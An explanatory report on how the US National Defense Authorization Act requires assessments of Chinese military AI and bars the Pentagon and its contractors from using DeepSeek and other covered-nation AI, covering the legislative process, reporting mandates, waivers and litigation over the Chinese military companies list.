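# How US defense law tracks Chinese military AI and restricts AI from adversary nations

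## How Congress uses the annual defense bill to deal with Chinese military AI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the US Congress sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Each act is named for a fiscal year, which begins in October, so the FY2026 NDAA covers October 2025 through September 2026. Most of its roughly three thousand pages concern pay, ships, bases and contracts, but a handful of provisions deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in China. Some require the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; the Trump administration also calls it the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies to assess how China's armed forces use AI. Others bar the Pentagon from buying or using AI from certain companies in a "covered nation", which in these laws means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

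China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made AI an official goal. PLA theorists describe modernization in three stages: mechanized forces, "informatized" forces built on networks, sensors and precision weapons, and finally "intelligentized" warfare. In intelligentized warfare, AI sorts sensor data, recommends or makes decisions for commanders, and directs large numbers of unmanned weapons, so the advantage goes to the side that understands the situation and acts on it sooner. The Chinese government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching, and in 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called on the PLA to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. These stated aims are weak evidence of what the PLA has fielded, and much of the reporting that Congress requires is meant to find that out.

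### Why the bill passes every year

Congress has enacted a defense authorization every year since 1961, generally with wide support from both parties (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, Time). Headlines that call the NDAA a spending bill are slightly misleading, because it authorizes spending while a separate appropriations bill supplies the money. The Senate's version of the FY2027 appropriations bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

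Congress passes the NDAA every year, even though the act does not pay for anything. Part of the reason is that the Pentagon's authority to pay many enlistment and retention bonuses runs out every 31 December unless Congress renews it, and most military construction projects need specific authorization. The bill is also known in Washington as "must-pass", a label that appears in the title of CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). That reputation attracts provisions that would struggle to get a vote alone, which in turn give members more reason to pass the bill. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists what one Iowa congressman placed in the FY2026 act, including survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers and a program for developing technology with Taiwan.

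Congress has also used the annual defense bill, the NDAA, to restrict Chinese AI. In February 2025, House members introduced a separate bill to keep DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, off government devices. That bill had not reached a floor vote by December, when Congress included a DeepSeek ban for the Pentagon in the FY2026 NDAA.

### From committee to signature

After the president sends Congress a budget request, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists a chairman's mark (the chairman's draft of the whole bill) and texts from seven subcommittees. One subcommittee covers cyber, information technologies and innovation, so a provision on AI would naturally start there. Another covers intelligence and special operations. The full committee meets to debate and amend the draft (a "markup") and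 votes to send it to the floor. The Senate committee follows a similar path but closes most of its markup to the public.

The House can pass the defense bill by a simple majority. Its Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, decides beforehand which amendments members may offer and can add conditions of its own. In the Senate, the bill needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A party with a bare majority can therefore write the House bill alone, but rarely the Senate bill, and both chambers must agree on the final text.

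The House and Senate negotiate that final text. Congress can convene a formal conference committee, but in most recent years the chair and the senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee have led informal talks instead. Negotiators go through the two bills provision by provision. If both chambers have restricted a Chinese company in different words, the negotiators must pick one wording or write a third. If only one chamber has acted, they can keep the provision, narrow it or drop it. Many China provisions change most at this stage, and the public sees little of the process until the text appears. Each chamber then votes on the same text, usually within days, and the president signs or vetoes it.

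The FY2026 act went through all these stages. The House passed its version in September 2025 by a close, largely partisan vote of 231 to 196. The Senate passed its own, S. 2296, by 77 to 20 in October, as Ripon Advance reported. The negotiators put their compromise into a different bill, S. 1071, which was originally about a single grave in a Texas veterans' cemetery. Congress often replaces the contents of an unrelated bill, called a "shell", because that bill has already cleared some procedural steps. The House passed the compromise on 10 December by a wider, bipartisan vote of 312 to 112. The Senate followed a week later, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025.

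### Ordering an assessment and forbidding a purchase

Congress uses two tools in this field. One is the reporting mandate, which orders a named official to answer a set of questions for specified committees by a deadline, and usually allows a classified annex. It does not require companies to change what they sell. It gives Congress information and a formal occasion to question the Pentagon about it.

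Congress can easily pass mandates but has trouble enforcing them. Officials face no fine for a report that is late or lacks detail. Congress can complain in a hearing or withhold money. The FY2026 act withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary of Defense's office until the Pentagon handed over several overdue items, including unedited video of US strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress does not respond this strongly to most late reports.

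In a prohibition, Congress writes that an agency "may not" buy, use or contract for a given thing after a given date, then adds exceptions and says who may grant waivers. Officials turn the ban into procurement rules, which for the Pentagon are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and those rules add clauses to contracts. A company that signs such a clause and knowingly misstates its compliance can face penalties under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. This makes a ban more forceful than a mandate, but it applies only to what its definitions cover. A supplier can avoid the ban if the drafters define the product or the company too narrowly, while an overly broad definition makes contractors spend money checking for risks that hardly exist.

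### Which words carry legal force

Journalists often say a measure is "in the NDAA" when it is only in one chamber's bill or in the report a committee published with the bill. The difference affects what the Pentagon must do.

The defense bill has no legal force until it is enacted. House and Senate negotiators may remove a provision on Chinese AI that was in the House version in July before the final bill in December.

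Each committee also publishes a long report explaining its bill, in which it often "directs" the Secretary of Defense to brief members on some topic by a certain date. The report is not part of the text that Congress enacts and the president signs. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that committee report language about how an agency should spend its money is not legally binding unless Congress puts it in the statute. Pentagon officials still tend to comply, because the same committee will write next year's bill. A direction in a report is therefore probably enough to get a briefing on PLA drones, but it could not support a ban on buying from a company, because contractors would have no legal duty to obey it.

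The negotiators also publish a joint explanatory statement with the final text, which records what they kept and dropped and sometimes adds directions. Courts and officials can use it to interpret the act, but it does not replace the act's words. Enacted text also varies in force. The secretary must submit a report if the act says the secretary "shall" do so, but can choose whether to act if it says "may". A "sense of Congress" is a nonbinding opinion.

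### Earlier acts aimed at China

Congress's earliest tool for dealing with Chinese military AI was a reporting mandate. Section 1202 of the FY2000 NDAA, which became law in October 1999, required the Secretary of Defense to report every year on China's military strategy and the likely course of the PLA's technological development over the following two decades. This annual report is commonly called the China Military Power Report. The drafters did not have machine learning in mind, but their wording was broad enough that the Pentagon could cover AI when it became important, without waiting for Congress to ask.

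The prohibition in Section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA, enacted in August 2018, shaped later ones. A year earlier, Congress had used the NDAA to bar federal agencies from using products of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Section 889 also named companies, this time Chinese ones. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE and, for security-related purposes, video and radio equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. After consulting the director of national intelligence or the director of the FBI, the Secretary of Defense can add equipment from other companies that he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns or controls.

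Section 889 has two main parts. The first, in effect since August 2019, bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on the banned products as a substantial or essential component. The second, in effect since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that itself uses such equipment or services, even in offices that do no government work. The second part is much broader, so a firm selling boots to the Army has to know what is inside its own telephone network. Congress made some exceptions, such as for equipment that cannot route or read user traffic, and let agency heads grant temporary waivers.

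Huawei challenged the law in court, arguing among other things that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020, treating the law as a decision about how the government spends its own money rather than as a punishment. That reasoning gives lawmakers some confidence that a procurement ban naming a foreign supplier would survive a lawsuit, even outside telecommunications.

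Section 1260H of the FY2021 NDAA requires the Pentagon to publish, every year through 2030, a list of "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. The definition includes firms that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, so a company need not make weapons to qualify. The list itself bans nothing, but Congress later attached contracting restrictions to it.

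The Pentagon does not always carry out congressional mandates promptly. Congress had ordered a similar list in the FY1999 NDAA, but the Pentagon took more than two decades to release the first version, in June 2020. Trump vetoed the FY2021 act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to China, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

In the FY2026 act, Congress extended its practice of naming specific companies from equipment to AI models. Section 1532 names DeepSeek and its backer, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, and also covers a wider class of AI companies tied to covered nations. An AI model is harder to define than a telephone switch, and Section 889 is only a partial guide to how to define one.

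### The FY2027 bill

The next act, for fiscal 2027, has been unusually contentious. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill, H.R. 8800, late on 4 June 2026, after what Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described as politically charged debates, including over the war with Iran. The Senate committee approved its version, S. 4784, the same month by 18 to 9, compared with 26 to 1 a year earlier.

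The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when the vote to move ahead was 50 to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*, reported for Reuters that the vote followed party lines. The majority leader, John Thune, was the only Republican to vote no, which he did because Senate rules let a senator who voted with the winning side bring the question back. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. According to Lee, the House rule for the debate provided for attaching the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

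The dispute was over Iran, the level of defense spending and voter identification. The China provisions do not seem to have been at issue, but they advance only if the whole bill does. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), a guide from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, still compared the full House's bill with a Senate bill that only a committee had approved.

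By early December, the NDAA was most likely to pass as part of a package. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that on 3 December Thune filed a motion to advance a shell bill that could carry the NDAA and stopgap funding to keep the government open after 11 December. Thune told reporters that the NDAA had "come together" well enough to pass if there was a bill to carry it, and that the text of a deal could appear within days. It was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept the limits on operations against Iran that Democrats wanted in return.

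If the package fails, the FY2027 bills will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027, and the committees will have to start again in a House with a Democratic speaker. Section 889 and the FY2026 restrictions on Chinese AI will stay in force because neither lapses with the fiscal year. The new mandates and bans in the FY2027 bills will have no effect unless the next Congress enacts them.

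## What Congress requires the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to assess

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study Chinese military AI in two main ways. An annual report on China's armed forces, which Congress first required in 1999, covers AI along with ships, missiles and other military capabilities. The FY2026 NDAA created a committee of senior officials that is supposed to study AI more advanced than anything now in use. The intelligence agencies also report to Congress on China, though their mandates are less specific about AI.

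### The China Military Power Report

Chris Estep, who worked on the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific policy team until January 2025, wrote in *Make the Pentagon's China Report Really Matter* (2025) that Congress, foreign governments and outside experts regard the Pentagon's annual China report as the most authoritative public evaluation of China's military. According to Estep, the first edition, in 2000, had 23 pages, and the 2024 edition was roughly ten times as long.

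The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) opens by reprinting the law that requires it, Section 1202 of the FY2000 NDAA, as amended. The law requires the report "in both classified and unclassified form", and the public sees only the unclassified version. The law has covered the PLA's technological development from the start, and Congress has since added a list of specific topics, one of which ends with the words "other advanced technologies". AI fits under both headings, but officials still have a lot of room to decide how much to write about it and what to measure.

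With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, wants lawmakers to ask the Pentagon a more specific question. Its proposal in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for this year's bill, would have the Pentagon assess progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its FY2027 bill lists an extension of the report, but no new topic of this kind.

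Pentagon staff write the report and coordinate it with other departments and agencies, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *DoD Releases 2019 Report on Military and Security Developments in China* (2019). Political appointees also influence the text. In the preface to the 2025 edition, officials wrote that relations with China under President Trump were stronger than they had been in many years, and on the next page that China's military buildup had made the US homeland "increasingly vulnerable". Both statements may be true, but the first was included for diplomatic reasons, so the second is a better starting point for readers who want evidence about the PLA.

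The annual deadline seems to be 31 January, the date on which the mandate expires. If so, the Pentagon has missed it by months. Erickson (2024), a China scholar who keeps a public archive of the reports, gives release dates of 19 October 2023 and 18 December 2024 for two recent editions. The 2025 edition came out on 23 December 2025. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a 2026 edition by early December 2026, but the previous two editions also came out later in December.

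As the law stood in September 2025, the mandate was due to end on 31 January 2027. *H.R. 5180* (2025), a bill that Representative Brad Finstad introduced that month, would have moved the date to 2030 and added biotechnology and other emerging technologies to the required topics. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto proposed her own extension ten days later in the *China Military Power Transparency Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate committee's FY2027 bill would extend the mandate through 31 January 2032. Without an extension, the Pentagon could still publish the report but would no longer have to.

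### AI in the 2025 edition

Most of what officials wrote about AI in the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) fits into a few paragraphs near the end, in a chapter on special topics. Throughout 2024, they wrote, China invested in AI for five military purposes:

- unmanned systems
- collecting and analyzing intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data
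- helping commanders make decisions
- cyber operations
- information campaigns

An earlier chapter explains what the PLA wants from the data analysis. The PLA's "core operational concept" is multi-domain precision warfare, in which sensors and command systems from every service feed a single network. In a future war with the United States, AI and big-data tools would sort through the information fast enough for commanders to find weak points in the way US forces operate and direct forces from several services against them. Officials also judged that the PLA was "almost certainly" working to add more AI to its wargames, though this judgment did not extend to whether the work had succeeded.

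The Pentagon's clearest judgment about China's position in this edition is that China narrowed the performance gap with the leading US large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Chinese companies and universities made progress in 2024 on LLMs and on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The Pentagon described such models as "useful for" writing code for cyber operations, answering decision-makers' questions, and tailoring synthetic content for influence operations, but did not report that any PLA unit was using them for these tasks.

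China was further behind in hardware. Through 2024 it trailed the West in the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models, and was looking for workarounds, including a chip that combines electronic and light-based components. A Chinese weapons research academy had improved an on-chip laser for this kind of chip. The Pentagon judged the United States to be ahead in both models and chips but did not quantify either lead.

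The passage on LLMs describes how the PLA reaches civilian AI researchers under military-civil fusion, through conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. Officials wrote that these channels gave the PLA "an opportunity" to put recent private-sector advances into military systems. The passage does not name any developer, not even DeepSeek. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC appear a few paragraphs later as recipients of local government money for semiconductors.

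The 2024 edition was narrower on generative AI but more concrete. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes a passage about deepfakes and other synthetic media. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content. Officials suggested that generative AI could make up for this shortage, and named Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei among the companies developing the technology. The next year's edition listed more possible uses and assessed the gap with US models, but its discussion of LLMs left out the company names, which makes it less helpful for deciding which suppliers to restrict.

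### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The section does not list the under secretary for policy, whose office includes the Indo-Pacific team that works on the China Military Power Report. The Secretary could easily fix this by adding a representative of that office, as the section allows.

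Most of the committee's work concerns the Pentagon's own adoption of advanced AI, but two of its six duties are about adversaries. It must assess how adversaries' AI technology, operations and military doctrine may develop over different periods, including any pursuit of AGI. It must also analyze the threat from their use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against it. Congress did not name China in these duties, but China is the obvious candidate.

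Congress also did not define AGI in the section. If the committee takes the term to mean AI that does most expert work on a computer, it may find that China is fairly close. If it takes the term to mean a system that can run a research program or a military campaign without people, the same evidence would put China much further away. Unless the committee states its definition, readers will have a hard time telling whether a disagreement over its findings is about China's progress or about what AGI means.

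The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex, and must publish the unclassified part. The committee continues until the end of 2027.

Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) calculated that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who may write something that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The Pentagon doesn't have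 to announce either, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

At least one senator has tried to give the committee a more specific agenda. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 3 March 2026 to request a staff-level briefing within 60 days. In the letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks wrote that DeepSeek had "caught much of our national security community by surprise" the year before. He asked how well the government could predict what Chinese models would do before their release, and for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap between the US and China in model performance and total computing power for training.

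Some of his questions go well beyond the statute. He asks whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States would notice if China were close to that point. He also asks whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal that China was training a model in a secret data center. These questions are much better than the general ones in Section 1535 because an analyst could give answers that later events could prove wrong. But the committee is not legally required to address any of them.

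### What the intelligence agencies must report

In recent years Congress has often attached the annual Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets policy for the intelligence agencies, to the NDAA, so a defense bill can contain orders to the CIA. According to Lottering's *2025 Intel Authorization Bill*, the FY2025 version called for detailed reports on China, with biotechnology a prominent subject. It also called on the agencies to strengthen their own work on AI.

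Section 6602 of the FY2026 act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track the performance of AI that their agencies buy or build, including its safety, accuracy and lawfulness, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. It does not require an assessment of China's AI. The intelligence titles do not seem to require a regular public report devoted to Chinese military AI.

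Congress also requires an annual report on worldwide threats, under Section 617 of the FY2021 Intelligence Authorization Act, which it passed as part of a spending package rather than an NDAA. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has a section on AI about a page long. It is dated March 2026 and uses information available up to 14 March, so it was much more recent than the Pentagon's report. It is also much less detailed, since it covers threats from every part of the world and looks mainly at the coming year.

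Congress learns more in private than from public reports. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that she and her colleagues had recently had a classified briefing on the AI race, particularly with China, and that she wanted more of that conversation to happen in public, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) transcript. The government may therefore know more than its weak public reports show, but those reports leave outsiders, including the companies that have to follow the resulting laws, unable to judge how good the evidence is.

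### The proposed cell for adversary AI

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more permanent arrangement in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to create an "analytical cell" to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI and advanced military AI. The staff would need expertise in the PLA, AI and intelligence analysis, and would work with the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

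At least once a year, the cell would produce a classified assessment of adversaries' military AI, including its use in autonomous weapons, command and control, cyber operations and electronic warfare. It would also keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, listing the people and institutions behind each program, the supplies it depends on and when analysts expect results. Analysts could then check whether a program expected to deliver in 2027 did so. Harrigan also defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, from cyber offense to self-improvement.

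Nearly all of the cell's output would be secret, so it would help Congress and the Pentagon far more than the public. It is unclear whether the bill the House passed in July includes the amendment. The Senate committee's summary lists no similar body, and its AI items are almost entirely about the Pentagon's own systems.

### Plans, purchases and working systems

Analysts who work from public sources can learn about a military AI system when a PLA theorist writes about the idea, a laboratory publishes research, a unit asks for bids on equipment, or troops try the system in an exercise. At each stage they learn more about whether the system works, but armed forces also have more reason to hide it as it gets closer to use in combat.

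The 2025 edition mostly describes the early stages of the PLA's military use of AI. Pentagon officials wrote that in 2024 the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare and experimenting with AI-enabled capabilities. But they also wrote that AI and unmanned systems "increasingly appear" in PLA exercises and training, and that the PLA was "investing in and fielding" technologies that include automated detection and tracking from satellites. They did not estimate how many units had such systems or how well the systems performed, so the report does not establish whether AI has made PLA units more effective in combat.

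ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by two House committees that drew on procurement records. According to the summary, the PLA had sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for a command system. Other applications included "intelligent attack" in cyber training ranges and generating medical records. The PLA had also explored using several Chinese models on isolated internal networks for software development and AI agents.

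A request for servers shows that a unit had a need, specified a product and probably had money for it. It does not show that China's military "uses" AI for cyber drills, as the summary's headline says, because the supplier may never have delivered, or the unit may have tried the model and gone back to its old software. Still, these records name particular models and tasks, which the Pentagon's passage on LLMs does not, and they are good evidence that PLA interest has moved beyond journal articles.

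Research papers can also show when Chinese military researchers use American models, which a comparison of national models misses. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defense purposes (Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If PLA laboratories can learn from the best American models, the gap between Chinese and American models is a poor guide to what those laboratories can build. Here too, the evidence is about research, not weapons in service.

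Outdated information is a bigger problem for AI than for most of the report's subjects. A destroyer that the PLA Navy had in 2024 is probably still in its fleet. The Pentagon's judgments on LLMs and GPUs also describe 2024, but it didn't publish them until the last days of 2025. They were apparently still its latest public judgments in December 2026, when the information was about two years old. Estep blames the report's length for part of the delay and proposes shorter, more frequent public updates, which would be especially useful for AI.

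The Pentagon sometimes revisits an old forecast. The 2025 edition cites its 2020 forecast that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads would double over a decade from the low 200s. That forecast was much too low. The stockpile had already reached the low 600s by the end of 2024, and the Pentagon now expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

Officials were less careful with satellite counts in the same edition. They wrote on one page that China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites as of January 2024, and a few pages later that it launched 67 in 2024, bringing the total to more than 500. These numbers do not add up, perhaps because officials counted different kinds of satellites, but they did not explain the difference.

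The AI passages contain no review of earlier forecasts. Such a review would be hard because a gap that has "narrowed" could be almost any size, whereas warheads can be counted at least roughly. If officials published an estimate of the gap in months, or a range for China's total training compute, the next edition could show whether they had been right. Banks asked for such an estimate in his letter, and the steering committee could include one in the public part of its January report.

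## Which AI products the Pentagon and its contractors may not use

In the FY2026 NDAA, Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and its backer, High Flyer, without waiting for better assessments of Chinese military AI. It left the Secretary of Defense to decide whether to restrict AI from other Chinese companies. Separate provisions limit contracts with companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, whatever they sell.

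### The ban on DeepSeek

The main rule is Section 1532 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days from enactment, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using covered AI in their work on Pentagon contracts.

Covered AI means any AI that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed. It also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least a 20 percent stake. Congress set no minimum for funding or support, so AI from a start-up that took a small grant from High Flyer would seem to be covered.

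The contractor ban is narrower than Section 889, the 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment, because it applies only to work on a Pentagon contract. A shipbuilder's marketing staff could still use DeepSeek to write advertisements for commercial customers. But Section 1532 has no exception for a contractor that unknowingly uses a banned product, so a company could break the law by using a software tool whose vendor had not disclosed that it was built on a DeepSeek model. The section also does not mention subcontractors, who do much of the work on large defense programs.

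### Other Chinese AI companies

For everyone else, the Secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance, also within 30 days. The guidance would remove AI developed by a "covered artificial intelligence company" if he determined that it posed a risk to national security. Contractors have to stop using that AI only if he issues the guidance. He could have met his legal duty by considering the guidance without issuing it, and he did not have to tell Congress what he decided.

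A covered AI company is one that produces or provides AI models or applications and meets at least one of these tests:

- It is on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, or on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's main export-control and sanctions lists.
- It is "domiciled" in a covered nation.
- A covered nation has "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence over it, as the Secretary determines under the security rules for companies that handle classified work.

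Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring DeepSeek's systems, but the Pentagon may use other systems from covered nations until the Secretary acts. The Congressional Research Service wrongly wrote in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that the section also prohibits "systems from covered nations". The law firm Freshfields seems to make a similar mistake when it describes "Covered AI" as a "multi-faceted" category that requires contractors to look into a model's origins and ownership. It may still be sensible for contractors to check, since the Secretary could issue guidance at any time, but a Chinese model is not necessarily illegal for them to use.

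Congress did not define "domiciled". Lawyers often treat a company as domiciled where it is incorporated, and many Chinese technology companies have a parent company incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has a Cayman parent and headquarters in Hangzhou. In the 2024 law on TikTok, Congress avoided this problem by also covering companies with their headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary country. Alibaba is on the Section 1260H list, so its domicile makes no difference for now. Domicile would matter more for an unlisted developer with a holding company outside China, though the Secretary could still cover that developer by finding that China controls it.

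### Waivers

The Secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case if he determines that it is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
- mission-critical functions

The Pentagon needs the second of these to study the models it is meant to guard against. The last is broad enough to cover almost any important program. When the Secretary grants a waiver, he must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk, but he doesn't have to notify Congress or set an end date.

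Congress was much stricter about telecommunications. The Pentagon's July 2026 procurement memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contains the rules for Huawei and ZTE equipment in nuclear and homeland defense missions. The Secretary can waive these rules only once, for one year, and must certify to the congressional defense committees that the Pentagon is removing the equipment.

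### Intelligence agencies

A separate provision, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write standards requiring the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. National security systems are used for purposes such as intelligence, codebreaking and command of forces, so an agency's payroll software would not normally count. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes.

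The wording is narrower than in Section 1532. It covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which clearly includes the chatbot on DeepSeek's website and phone app. It's less clear that it includes a DeepSeek model that an agency has downloaded and built into its own software. The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are part of the Pentagon, so Section 1532's broader ban applies to them anyway. The difference in wording matters mainly for agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA.

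### The Chinese military companies list

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD to the Section 1260H list, which then had 188 companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Congress has tied two contracting bans to the list. The Pentagon wrote both into its rules in a 29 June memo, an earlier version of its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

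Under the first ban, in Section 805 of the FY2024 NDAA, the Pentagon may not sign new contracts with listed companies or companies they control. The ban took effect on 30 June 2026, with exceptions for components and for contracts the Pentagon had already awarded. From 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy listed companies' products and services through third parties, as Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

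Under the second ban, in Section 851 of the FY2025 NDAA, the Pentagon may not award a contract to a company whose lobbying firm also works for a company on the list. The ban doesn't apply if the contractor made reasonable inquiries and concluded that its lobbyists had no such client. When the ban took effect, Washington's big lobbying firms rushed to drop their Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). Alibaba had sued the Pentagon in June, and on 5 July a federal judge in California temporarily exempted it from the lobbying ban while she considered whether the ban was constitutional.

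This explains why the Pentagon told contracting officers in the July memo that they "must not apply" the definition of a Chinese military company to Alibaba. The exception covers only the lobbying ban, but that limit appears a page after the instruction, which is in the opening paragraph. "For all other purposes", contracting officers must treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company. On 26 October the judge granted a preliminary injunction against enforcing the lobbying ban over Alibaba's lobbyists, but this did not remove Alibaba from the list either.

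Other companies have challenged the list itself in court, with some success. In August an appeals court found merit in drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support the Pentagon's conclusion that it contributed to China's defense industry. The court sent the case back to the judge who had ruled against DJI. That month the biotech company WuXi AppTec won an injunction blocking its listing, as Baptista and Chen reported. These cases matter for AI because the list is the simplest way to show that a developer is a covered AI company. If courts demand better public evidence for listings, the Pentagon may have to rely more on the vaguer tests of domicile and control.

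### What the Pentagon has done so far

By early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published an order removing DeepSeek, guidance on other covered AI companies, or a DFARS clause to put Section 1532 into contracts. The July memo's section on Chinese military companies implements six earlier laws but not Section 1532. In October the Pentagon's contracting policy chief issued separate guidance on buying AI, intended to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

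The Pentagon may have issued an internal order that is not public. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026, but the notice did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Navy had already told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, before Congress acted.

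The lack of a clause is a bigger problem for contractors. The ban's wording seems to bind them even if the Pentagon never writes a rule. But without a clause, they have no official guidance on how carefully to check their software, whether to question their subcontractors, or how to request a waiver. The government would also find it harder to accuse a company of lying about its compliance if it never asked the company to certify it.

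The Pentagon could partly fix this without a new clause, because a standard clause in federal contracts already requires companies to follow exclusion orders issued under the 2018 supply-chain security law that DHS used. Under that law, an interagency council can recommend excluding a supplier. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). It is unclear whether the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence has issued an order against DeepSeek.

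### A coding assistant on American servers

Suppose a contractor writes logistics software for the Army and runs an AI coding assistant for its programmers on its own servers in Virginia. The assistant uses an open-weight model, so called because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, or "weights."

A contractor that uses an assistant built on DeepSeek's weights for Pentagon work is breaking the law unless it has a waiver. Section 1532 applies to any AI that DeepSeek developed, including copies on American servers. The contractor could still use the assistant for other customers. Giving the model some extra training would probably not exempt it, because DeepSeek would still have developed most of it, though Congress did not say how much a second company must change a model to become its developer.

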